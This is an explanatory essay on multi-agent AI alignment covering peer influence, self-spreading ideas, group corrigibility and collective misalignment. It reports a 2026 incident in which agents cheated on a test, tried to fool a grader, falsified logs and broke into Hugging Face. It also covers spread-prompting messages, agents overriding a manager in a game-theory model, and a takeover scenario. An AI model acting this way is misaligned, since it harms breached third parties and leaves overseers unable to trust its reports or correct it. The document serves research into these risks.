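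In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group settles on the opposite side from its own leaning, whether the question is about policing or about cats and dogs. On many of the political questions, people disagree about which answer is right. The results therefore show that a majority can override a model's preference when someone asks for its opinion, but not that a majority could get the same model to help with a crime. In the study's equation, strong leanings are the hardest to override, which gives some reason for optimism because developers train models to refuse serious harm. But the researchers didn't test refusals, so the study doesn't show how strongly models lean toward refusing.

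### Pushing a group over, and back

A group can end up on the wrong side even if it didn't start there. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that always supported one opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50 ordinary ones, and the shift lasted after they left. On a similar energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For the most vulnerable pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough. The effect depends on what each agent sees, so a small minority that posts constantly, or an attacker who invents a list of peers, can have the same effect as a real majority.

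The same theory predicts how many stubborn agents it takes. If $N_s$ of them join $N$ ordinary agents, and $s$ is 1 when they support A and −1 when they support B, each ordinary agent responds to

$$m_{\text{seen}} = \frac{N m + N_s s}{N + N_s}$$

instead of $m$. For 50 agents with $\beta = 2$ and a leaning of 0.1, pushing the group from A to B takes 15 stubborn agents, but pushing it back takes only 6, because the agents' own leaning then helps. In between, the group stays where it last was. Two groups with identical members can therefore hold opposite opinions because of pressure that ended long ago, even though no agent in either group remembers it. An owner who inspected the agents one at a time would find no difference between the two groups.

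### Can harmless conversations predict a harmful shift?

If agents respond to one another in a regular pattern, a developer might measure that pattern before anyone attacks. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried this with 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B that monitored computer security alerts. Each agent could escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in pairs, and each remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert. The prompt awarded 100 points for matching a partner and took away 50 for differing, which gave the agents an incentive to agree. The experiment can't separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of copying peers, but it can still show whether the result is predictable.

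The forecast used only the rounds before the attack. From these, Magistrali and Shani worked out $g(d)$, the rate at which an agent dismissed the alert when it remembered $d$ dismissals by its partners. Suppose $k$ of the 12 agents are adversaries and the honest ones dismiss at rate $m$. The chance that a remembered choice was a dismissal is then

$$\phi = \frac{(12-k)m + k}{12},$$

and the honest agents should settle at the rate that reproduces itself:

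$$m = \sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d).$$

With two, four and five adversaries, the honest agents dismissed the alert at rates of 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%, close to the forecasts of 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%. However, the rates varied so little that a constant guess of 65% would also have met the researchers' target of being within five percentage points. Forecasts for groups of up to 48 agents met the target too, though they were usually slightly too high.

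Tests of single agents predicted group behavior less well in borderline cases. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing, and an agent on its own dismissed them at similar rates, 39% and 34%. A group with no adversaries dismissed the second alert more often than the first, by 28 points. For one of these alerts, a forecast based on a single agent overestimated the group's dismissal rate by 18 points. When the evidence was clear, however, groups mostly did what a single agent would have done.

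These groups also recovered when the researchers replaced the adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds of pressure. The average dismissal rate returned close to its original level. The same mathematics can explain both this recovery and the lasting shifts that De Marzo and colleagues found. A group can get stuck only if a small change in the majority produces a larger change in the agents' choices, which is what $\beta > 1$ means. Magistrali and Shani estimated that a change in their group would shrink to at most 0.9 of its size at each step, though their margin of error included values above 1. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that followed the majority least in De Marzo and colleagues' study, so a model that follows its peers more closely might not recover.

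Showing the agents one another's explanations had mixed results. For one alert, three adversaries raised the dismissal rate by 21 points when honest agents couldn't read each other's explanations, and had almost no effect when they could. For another alert, the explanations made agents more willing to dismiss it even without an attack. Under attack, groups that saw explanations reached a sustained 75% dismissal rate 39 rounds earlier, on average, than groups that saw random text of the same length. A developer who measured only how much the attack changed the group would have judged the explanations helpful.

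### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

An agent can also pass on an idea deliberately. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas or goals that, once adopted, lead an agent to spread them to others. They used an automated search to write messages that would spread, then tested the messages in two settings. In the first, six copies of a model worked together on a software project, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote. Some causes were benign, such as protecting whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. Each agent kept a memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected if its file showed it advocating the cause by the end.

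The second setting tested whether an idea could spread further. Two agents exchanged messages, then the program erased their conversation but kept their files. Any agent that had picked up the idea then met new agents. The number of carriers can keep growing if each carrier passes the idea to more than one other agent on average, so if the idea spreads with probability $p$ at each meeting, a carrier must meet more than $1/p$ new agents.

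How often an agent passed the idea on depended heavily on where it had stored it. Each agent could edit a file of standing instructions, which the program loaded at the start of every session. Agents that saved the idea there passed it on in 55% of later meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for the number of infected agents to grow. Agents that saved it in another file often overlooked it and passed it on in only 17% of meetings, so each would need about six. Agents with no task and no settled instructions were the easiest to infect. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious of strangers.

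Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones. In the software team, the AI supremacy message worked on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. More capable models weren't always more resistant. When the messages were meant to make agents carry out a specific action instead of adopting a belief, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 still refused. After adopting the belief, some Gemini agents abandoned their project and wrote programs to spread it, but they probed the surrounding computer network in only one of 20 trials.

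Ideas changed as they spread because agents reworded them and blended them with their existing instructions. For example, a message about AI rights lost its claims about rights after several meetings and became a general practice of treating other minds as real. It was still spreading, but an attacker trying to spread a particular belief would have failed. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect more meaning to be lost among agents that differ more from one another.

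The most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions, with a warning that some ideas promote their own spread and an instruction not to comply with requests to pass something on. In the main tests, this stopped the spread completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 messages on Haiku 4.5 in search of one that could get past the warning, and none spread beyond the first new agent. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the idea from its own file.

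The warning works because these messages contain an explicit request to pass them on. A bias that spreads without such a request may be harder to recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Thought Virus* (2026) by Weckbecker and colleagues, in which ordinary-looking conversations shifted agents' preferences about animals without either side noticing. The bias weakened as it moved through the group but persisted. A preference for one animal over another is harmless, and a weakening bias is less worrying than one that grows, but even a weak bias could matter if it influenced many small decisions.

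Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched an archive of 1.4 million posts and discarded about half as part of a single spam campaign. About 2,000 of the remaining posts, from roughly 400 accounts, seemed to be attempts to start something that would spread. In the largest cluster, seven accounts that posted in sync wrote most of the messages. A few other agents followed the instructions and reposted them, but they stopped when the seven did, and they did not appear to have passed the idea on to anyone else. The only partial exception was a mock religion whose followers kept posting for a little while after its main promoter slowed down, though some of their human owners may have read about it. The search began with keywords for openly self-spreading messages, so it would probably have missed a gradual change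 in what agents considered normal.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents influenced one another on a much larger scale, and nobody had planned it as an experiment. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

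OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system that OpenAI provided for downloading software. The first message on what became the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

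By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents divided up the work, and a few became coordinators. Some recruited others for experiments that might help the group but could ruin the recruits' chances of completing their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressured them heavily.

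The agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they didn't use it because they believed a grader would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, much of the group's later work went into trying to fool the grader. The belief came from a research paper about the test, and agents passed it on to newcomers as established fact.

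The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, because agents thought private data there might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials, and the next day agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems and private data. About 700 agents took part. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, so the attack had already slowed when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

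METR's account has important gaps. The records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some entries to show a different command from the one they had run. The cases METR found were small trials of the technique, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed others. The broad numbers are more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted as they did, because the investigators could check the numbers against the messages.

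### Did the agents change one another?

Chassang interprets the incident as deviant agents winning the others over, and the timing supports him. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% before the main breakthrough on 11 July to more than 90% afterwards. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Agents that had been working on something else dropped it within hours.

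But many of these agents were already trying to cheat before they encountered other agents, which is how they found the board. The breakthrough also gave them a new opportunity, and an agent that had been willing to attack all along might have been waiting for one. Copies of the same model can also make the same choice without influencing one another. A reader commenting on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a similar but simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and communicating with others helped.

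The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk are harder to explain this way. An agent that cared only about its own score had no reason to volunteer for them. Some volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, but they still spent the rest of their runs helping strangers. One OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. If that training was the cause, the agents already had a habit of cooperating and used it for something harmful on the board, rather than acquiring a new motive from their peers.

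There is strong evidence that peers changed what the agents did, but whether peers changed what the agents were willing to do is much less clear. Peers supplied the target, the tools, the false belief about the grader and the requests for sacrifice. Not every agent joined in, and at least one declined after concluding that the activity was malicious. To settle the question, someone would have to give copies of the same model the same credentials and the same impossible tasks, with and without the message board, and compare how many attacked. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the internal model. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model after the incident.

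The distinction matters less for safety than it might seem, because either way, a test that kept the agents properly isolated would have missed what 700 of them could do together. Better training of each agent might have prevented the attack if they were willing from the start, but if they were willing only in a group, a developer would also have to test them in a group.

### Can corrections spread the same way?

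The channels that spread bad behaviour can also spread good behaviour. Warned agents cured infected ones, and honest replacements brought the alert monitors back to normal. On the OpenAI message board, agents developed signals for asking one another to hold or stop, but used them to protect their cheating projects. A developer could post corrections on such a board or add a few stubborn agents that always follow the rules. But the more readily agents accept corrections from their peers, the more readily they may accept false ones, and an attacker could disguise a harmful message as a correction.

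None of these experiments changed the agents' weights. The opinions lasted only as long as the group that held them, and the self-spreading ideas were stored in files that a person could delete. Training could make such changes more permanent. If a developer trains its next model on records of agents at work, that model could learn habits that began on a message board, and every new copy of it would start with them. Papadopoulos and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the attack had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR's investigation didn't cover how that tendency arose.

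Even an idea that is stored only in files can be hard to remove from a large group of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that someone would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the remaining ones could reinfect the others. A company can do this with agents on its own servers, but in the coffee town, 203 owners would have to agree to reset their agents on the same day.

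## Can a population be treated as one system with one principal?

If one person owned all 203 agents in the coffee town, that person could reset them on the same day without asking anyone. Defenders of the one-principal approach can argue that many populations are like this, or could be. An owner can run all its agents through a chain of command. A developer can keep every copy's weights the same, so that one correction reaches them all. Even if agents serve different people, aligning each agent might be enough, because well-aligned agents could foresee trouble, warn their principals and negotiate a solution.

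### One owner and a chain of command

Suppose Ana buys the other two shops. A head agent takes her instructions and divides the work among agents that handle pricing, deliveries and purchasing. A company with many employees can still be managed, and Ana's agents would be easier to manage than Ben's and Cleo's were. They have no reason to flood the roaster's website, because Ana bears the cost of every lost delivery. She can also choose the beans without a vote and shut down any agent.

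*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives this defence some formal support. It describes a small set of values that provably keeps an agent corrigible (open to correction and shutdown), even if the agent sees only part of its surroundings and can copy itself. Any sub-agents or successors it builds must also respect shutdown commands. If Ana's head agent had those values, an order to stop would reach every agent it had built.

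The guarantee doesn't cover agents that Ana buys from someone else. It also has limits if a hacker alters an agent, because no procedure can determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it is still safe, though checks over a limited number of steps remain possible.

Owning the agents doesn't make Ana their only principal, either, since developers and users may still have a claim on how the agents behave. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. A chain of submissive agents would pass down a harmful order as reliably as a good one. One company ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so common ownership alone can't be enough.

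### Do teams keep the ethics of their members?

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. In ten of the tasks, agents with specialised roles formed a consultancy that advised a simulated client. The researchers based each of these ten tasks on a recent enforcement action by a US federal agency, and in every task pursuing revenue conflicted with people's wellbeing. In the other two tasks, a project manager agent and several coding agents wrote a program of four to six files. One program had to recommend news articles to maximise views while keeping misinformation low, and no solution could do both perfectly.

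The researchers scored every solution for business success and for ethics, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. On all 12 tasks, the teams did better than single agents on business and worse on ethics. The gap was widest in some of the consulting tasks. When a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while a team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it identified this as predatory lending, and it proposed financial health programmes instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that refinanced automatically. It also added a compliance plan to reduce attention from regulators. Countrywide Financial, an American lender, paid a $335 million fine for a similar strategy.

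Shen and colleagues traced the gap to how the teams divided their work. An agent that only had to search the web or forecast revenue concentrated on that job and lost sight of the wider problem. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole program. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored the concerns or left them out of later conversations. The gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals, and human annotators also found it without knowing which solutions came from teams.

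The researchers tried flat, hierarchical, hub-and-spoke and random structures and found little difference between them, which suggests that a clearer hierarchy may not be much of a remedy. The share of agents with adversarial prompts and the choice of model both mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 gave similar results to Opus 4.1, but Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety in agents, showed much smaller ethics gaps in the consulting tasks. This is encouraging for the one-principal approach because it suggests that better individual agents can make better teams. Models from other developers also had smaller gaps, though they followed Anthropic's standards less closely to begin with.

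Because the researchers looked for tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, the results don't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. Each team served one client, and in the main comparison its members ran on the same model, so the study tested the effect of dividing up work, not the effects of learning or rival owners. It is also debatable whether the teams failed their clients. The bank got a more profitable plan, and the standards the team neglected came from the model's developer. But a bank that wanted to avoid a nine-figure fine might have preferred the single agent's advice. In effect, the team's members passed the client's goal along to each other but lost the limits on how to pursue it.

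### A mixed population with one organiser

The AI Village is a less controlled example of agents under one principal. In this long-running project, different models work in a shared environment on goals set by the organiser, AI Digest. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer and can use the internet and a group chat. Over nine months, the agents pursued 16 goals that took 20 to 80 hours each. By the end of that period, the Village had hosted 19 models, and 11 agents were running at once.

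The agents also keep memories between sessions. Shaastra, an Indian science magazine, reports that each agent (there were 15 by then) summarises every session and adds the summary to its own memory document. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, told the magazine that different agents tend to track different things. So agents with the same organiser and often the same goal still accumulate different records of what happened.

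The organisers have stayed in charge of this mixed population. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* says they have occasionally retired agents that disrupted others or couldn't use the Village's software, but hadn't needed to for many months. They don't fully control which agents stay, because others left when developers shut down their models. Their direction also doesn't guarantee sensible work. When the goal was to empty an inbox, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once.

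*What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following the Village's daily runs as an outside observer. Her account and AI Digest's are field observations. The models, the goals and the number of agents all changed over time, and there was no comparison Village without memories or with copies of a single model. The project shows that one organiser can direct a varied group for months when little is at stake, but we can't tell from it how the variety or the memories affected the agents' alignment.

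### Agents that wait alone but not together

A chain of command depends on agents that let people overrule them, a property called corrigibility. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group can lack corrigibility even if every member has it.

They started from an earlier model of a single agent, which can act immediately, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Waiting is useful because the human knows whether the action would do harm. But the human makes mistakes, which follow the Boltzmann model used in RLHF, except that a larger $\beta$ here means more of them. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Agrawal and colleagues showed that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

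$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent therefore asks unless it is confident enough. If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the agent waits when its expected gain or loss is at most 0.5.

Now suppose two agents under one marketing manager each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

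| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, with an expected payoff of 0.49 rather than 0.48 from launching. The same is true of agent 2, so each is corrigible alone. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching, and if agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch, overriding the manager, even though both would expect a higher payoff if they both waited.

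Each agent launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. When agent 2 is certain to launch, agent 1 cares about the difference its own campaign makes, which is $0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$. It expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. Under the rule for a single agent, that variance sets the limit for waiting at only 0.16. The expected difference is above this limit, so agent 1 launches without asking, even though it was unsure about its own campaign.

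Agrawal and colleagues also found a case where the problem disappears. If the joint result is the sum of what each action would achieve alone, any number of individually corrigible agents are corrigible together. But a small departure from this sum can be enough to make them incorrigible together. For example, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait for approval, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 and no longer waits. The researchers report similar failures for several other ways of combining the results.

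The model leaves out much of what a real firm could do. Its agents choose at the same moment, can't talk, and know each other's beliefs, which never change. They can also override the manager. A firm could avoid the problem by not giving its agents the power to launch anything without approval, although someone would then have to approve every launch. Letting the agents talk might help them agree to wait, or it might let one mislead the other.

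Both agents are trying to earn as much as possible for the firm. They disagree only about which campaign will work, as two agents might after learning from different customers. If agent 2 held agent 1's beliefs, the only such equilibrium would be for agent 1 to wait and agent 2 to scrap its campaign. Agent 2 still wouldn't ask the manager, so the group wouldn't count as corrigible, but neither agent would override anyone.

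In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example with two principals. Two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3. If only one acts immediately, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Whatever one system does, the other's best response is to do the same, so either both waiting or both acting can last. The researchers chose these payoffs for illustration, but the example shows how a country could lose a safeguard merely because it expected its rival to abandon one.

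Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar model. Each of their two agents can take one of two actions or ask a human to choose. In the cases they computed, both agents hold the same beliefs about which game they are in and how often the human chooses rationally. The pair counts as corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both to ask. The researchers found combinations of uncertainty and human rationality that produce this result, so a designer could try to build agents that stay within that range.

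The agents were more willing to ask a more rational human when neither agent's best action depended on the other's. But when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, a more rational human sometimes made an agent less willing to ask. An owner who replaced a careless supervisor with a better one might therefore get less deference.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied a defender that can ask a human for help against an adversary. If the defender believes the human is fully rational and on its side, some uncertainty about the payoffs is enough to make it ask. If it believes the human chooses at random, asking is never better than acting alone. With more adversaries and more possible actions, the defender is likely to ask less often, and the conditions for asking become much harder to compute. The researchers leave open whether learning could move agents out of the range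 in which they ask.

### Can one correction reach every copy?

A developer could avoid differences in belief by having all the agents share one model. This is easy if the weights never change, but if the copies learn separately, the developer has to combine what they have learned. One way is to average their changes. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in copy $i$'s weights and there are $n$ copies, each one restarts from

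$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

Federated learning uses this method to train a model on many phones or in many hospitals without collecting their data in one place.

Averaging deals well with isolated faults. Suppose each copy's change has a part that all the copies share and a part that comes from its own experience. If the individual parts are independent and point in no particular direction, averaging 1,000 copies shrinks them to about a thirtieth of their usual size, but the shared part survives in full. Merging would therefore remove most accidental drift and keep any drift that comes from the work, such as the loss of safety that Zhao and colleagues found in every model that learned from harmless tasks. Merging also leaves the developer with only one model to test. The developer has to correct the model after the merge, because a correction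 to one of 1,000 copies would shrink to a thousandth of its size in the average.

Averaging can also destroy useful differences. If customers at one shop accept frequent price changes and customers at another hate them, the average agent may suit neither shop. A developer could instead train one model on everyone's records, labelled by shop, so that it learns what works at each. This requires access to all the records, which Ana can provide if she owns all three shops. But when Ben was her competitor, he would probably not have wanted her agent to learn from his sales.

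Agents built on different models can't share weights, because a weight in one model has no counterpart in another. Their owners could pool written notes, but agents may interpret the same note differently. Even among copies of one model, merging weights leaves each agent's private notes in place. The copies also start to diverge again as soon as they go back to work, so the developer has to keep merging and testing for as long as they learn.

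### The production web

Agents with different owners usually don't share a commander or weights. The remaining argument for the one-principal approach is that well-aligned agents would deal sensibly with one another. Andrew Critch challenged this view in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended it in the comments.

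In Critch's story, companies use software to automate their management. The most automated companies make deals faster, so boards let their automated chief executives act with less and less supervision. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out. Critch attributes this to the pressure to produce, which would have the same effect whichever companies were involved.

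Christiano replied that these systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense. An aligned chief executive would tell its board what was coming and ask for help avoiding it. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. The systems in the story know they could do something much better for their principals, but they don't care.

Critch answered that a chief executive might begin by consulting its board regularly. The board finds the meetings slow and tells the executive to act alone. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead because competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between companies. Christiano thought a system that keeps its board happy while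 moving further from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment, but he accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

They also disagreed about whether alignment is a matter of degree. Critch warned against treating an almost perfectly aligned system as perfectly aligned, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees of alignment, but said the story is then dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

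The most important disagreement was about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. If everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one investor reinvests 95%, he estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is closer to a third:

$$\frac{10{,}000^{0.95/0.99}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.69.$$

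Critch replied that a small advantage could still matter early in a race. A group that cared only about efficiency might pull slightly ahead, more humane groups might copy its methods to keep up, and each step might be too small to prompt regulation. Christiano doubted that the ruthless groups would cooperate so well. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose business, whether or not it cared about people.

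Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that governments would step in because honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everyone else. He said these powers are few enough to bargain with each other and strong enough to control their companies. A different commenter objected that leaders might trust military systems that were loyal but bad at bargaining, which could start a war by mistake. Shulman thought an AI capable enough to be given that much authority could also forecast the risk.

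Christiano's argument works well against the story as Critch told it, because extinction is bad for every shareholder, so an agent that helped cause it without warning its principal would have failed that principal. The argument works less well when the principal gains from the harm, as the shop owners do when their agents keep coffee prices high. The customers' agents might warn the customers, but each customer loses only a dollar a bag and has little reason to organise the other 199.

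A warning also wouldn't resolve the prisoner's dilemma over delivery slots, because Ana and Ben would still need an enforceable agreement. Aligned agents could help draft one, and perhaps design better ways to negotiate. The truces that Anthropic's newer models reached suggest that this ability is improving. But the people the agents represent would have to accept the result, and the agents would have to finish negotiating before what they had learned about one another went out of date.

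### When can many agents count as one?

An owner can treat a population as one system if four conditions hold. These conditions are harder to meet when the agents have learned from different experiences or belong to different people.

| Condition | Same owner, different experience | Different owners |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can settle conflicting instructions | Holds | Fails unless the owners give someone that authority |
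| A correction reaches every agent and has the same effect | Fails if weights or notes have diverged, unless the owner can merge or reset them | Fails unless every owner cooperates |
| Agents that do part of a job still respect the limits on the whole | Uncertain, and can fail even among copies of one model | Fails if owners set different limits |
| No agent gains by acting before people approve | Can fail if agents disagree about what will work | Can also fail because the owners are rivals |

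When agents differ because they have had different experiences, their owner can work on most of the resulting problems by testing the whole group, merging what the agents learn, or requiring approval before they act. No one has the authority to do this across agents with different owners. Ana could meet all four conditions for the agents in her three shops, though they would be slower and each would know less about its own customers. She could not do the same for the other 200 agents in town, because they belong to the people who buy her coffee.

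## Can the group itself be what is aligned?

Nobody owns all the agents in the coffee town, but we can still ask whether they behave well as a group. Researchers call this *collective alignment*. Some people use the same phrase for training one model on the views of many people, as when a developer asks 10,000 people how a chatbot should talk about religion and trains it to reflect the range of their answers. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, call this kind of training preferential alignment. Preferential alignment doesn't guarantee collective alignment. If the shops' agents were all copies of a model trained on the views of everyone in town, they might still flood the roaster's website.

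### Alignment as a continuing process

Carichon and colleagues argue that agents in a group must be aligned in three ways at once. Their objectives must be compatible enough for them to finish a shared task, they must respect basic human values, and they must serve the preferences of the people they represent. After an earthquake, for example, agents for a charity, two governments and a transport company might all want to deliver medical aid. But the charity wants aid to go where it is needed most, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on an efficient delivery plan that neglects the people who need help most.

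In their view, most alignment research treats alignment as a lasting property that a developer gives a system once. In a group, agents adapt to one another, and those interactions partly shape people's preferences, so alignment has to be a continuing social process. They also warn that training agents to collaborate may make them conform too readily to a dominant agent.

Carichon and colleagues call an agent aligned in a social setting if its objectives fit with those of other agents without upsetting the balance among users' preferences and values, and if it ensures humanity's well-being. They accept that there may be no plan that satisfies everyone, and suggest choosing among plans that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. This test leaves a lot undecided. For example, all three of the shop owners' bean policies pass it, since any change of policy makes at least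 one owner worse off.

Their paper argues from social science and reports no experiments. A continuing process also has a risk, because the agents in it can change the standard that people judge them by. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, calls this *performative target shift*. For example, customers whose agents always accept five dollars for a bag of coffee may come to think of that price as normal. They would then have no complaint about the agents, even though the agents had not improved.

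*Deliberation and drift* (Hung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment within an agent from alignment of the group. In its simulation, four copies of GPT-4o decided which casualties to treat first after a disaster. One agent was told to seek the greatest overall benefit, one to follow moral duties, one to put individual liberty first and one to pursue a reward. The agents followed their assigned outlooks at first, but over five rounds of discussion their values drifted and the group became unstable. The reward-seeking agent sounded cooperative while giving answers that served its reward, a problem that tests of single agents had not revealed.

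This shows that an agent can behave differently in a group. It doesn't show that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, because the researchers gave one of the four a questionable aim from the start. Drift from an assigned outlook also isn't always a failure, since a doctor who gives way to a colleague's argument about consent may be making a better decision. The agents carried nothing from one session to the next, and no real patients or hospitals depended on them.

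### How could anyone measure a group's alignment?

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for a population of agents, people or both. It is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals in a particular area, such as prices. If any two different goals conflict completely, the score is

$$M = \frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g n_{g'}}{n(n-1)},$$

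where $n$ is the size of the population and $n_g$ is the number of members with goal $g$.

Suppose the three pricing agents want to sell coffee at five dollars, and three customers' agents want to buy it at four. The score is

$$M = \frac{2 \times 3 \times 3}{6 \times 5} = 0.6.$$

Nine of the 15 possible pairs are in conflict, which gives a score of 0.6. If all six agents also want the roaster's website to keep working, the score in that area is 0, and the average across the two areas is 0.3. The method can therefore treat two agents as aligned on one matter and opposed on another. It can also give less weight to goals that agents care less about, and account for goals that only partly conflict. In simulations with many agents, an even split between two opposed goals gives a score close to 0.5, and an even split among four gives about 0.75.

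A low score doesn't mean that the group behaves well, though. If we count only the three sellers, the score is 0, which Kierans and colleagues describe as perfect alignment, but these sellers are a cartel. If we count all 203 agents in the town, the score is only 0.03:

$$M = \frac{2 \times 3 \times 200}{203 \times 202} \approx 0.03.$$

Going from 3 customers to 200 makes the population look much better aligned, although more people are overpaying. This happens because the formula gives every agent the same chance of being picked, while each seller's price affects every customer. An agent with no goal also counts as in conflict with nobody, so customers who don't notice they are overpaying make the population look even better aligned. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that these are simplifying assumptions and discuss how to relax them.

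In their study of majorities, De Marzo and colleagues used as their standard the outcome a group would naturally reach from an even split. Comparing a group's actual outcome with this standard can reveal the influence of an old majority. But if pricing agents collude wherever they start, they would also collude from an even split, so the standard gives no reason to object to their collusion.

### Which agents survive in a farm economy?

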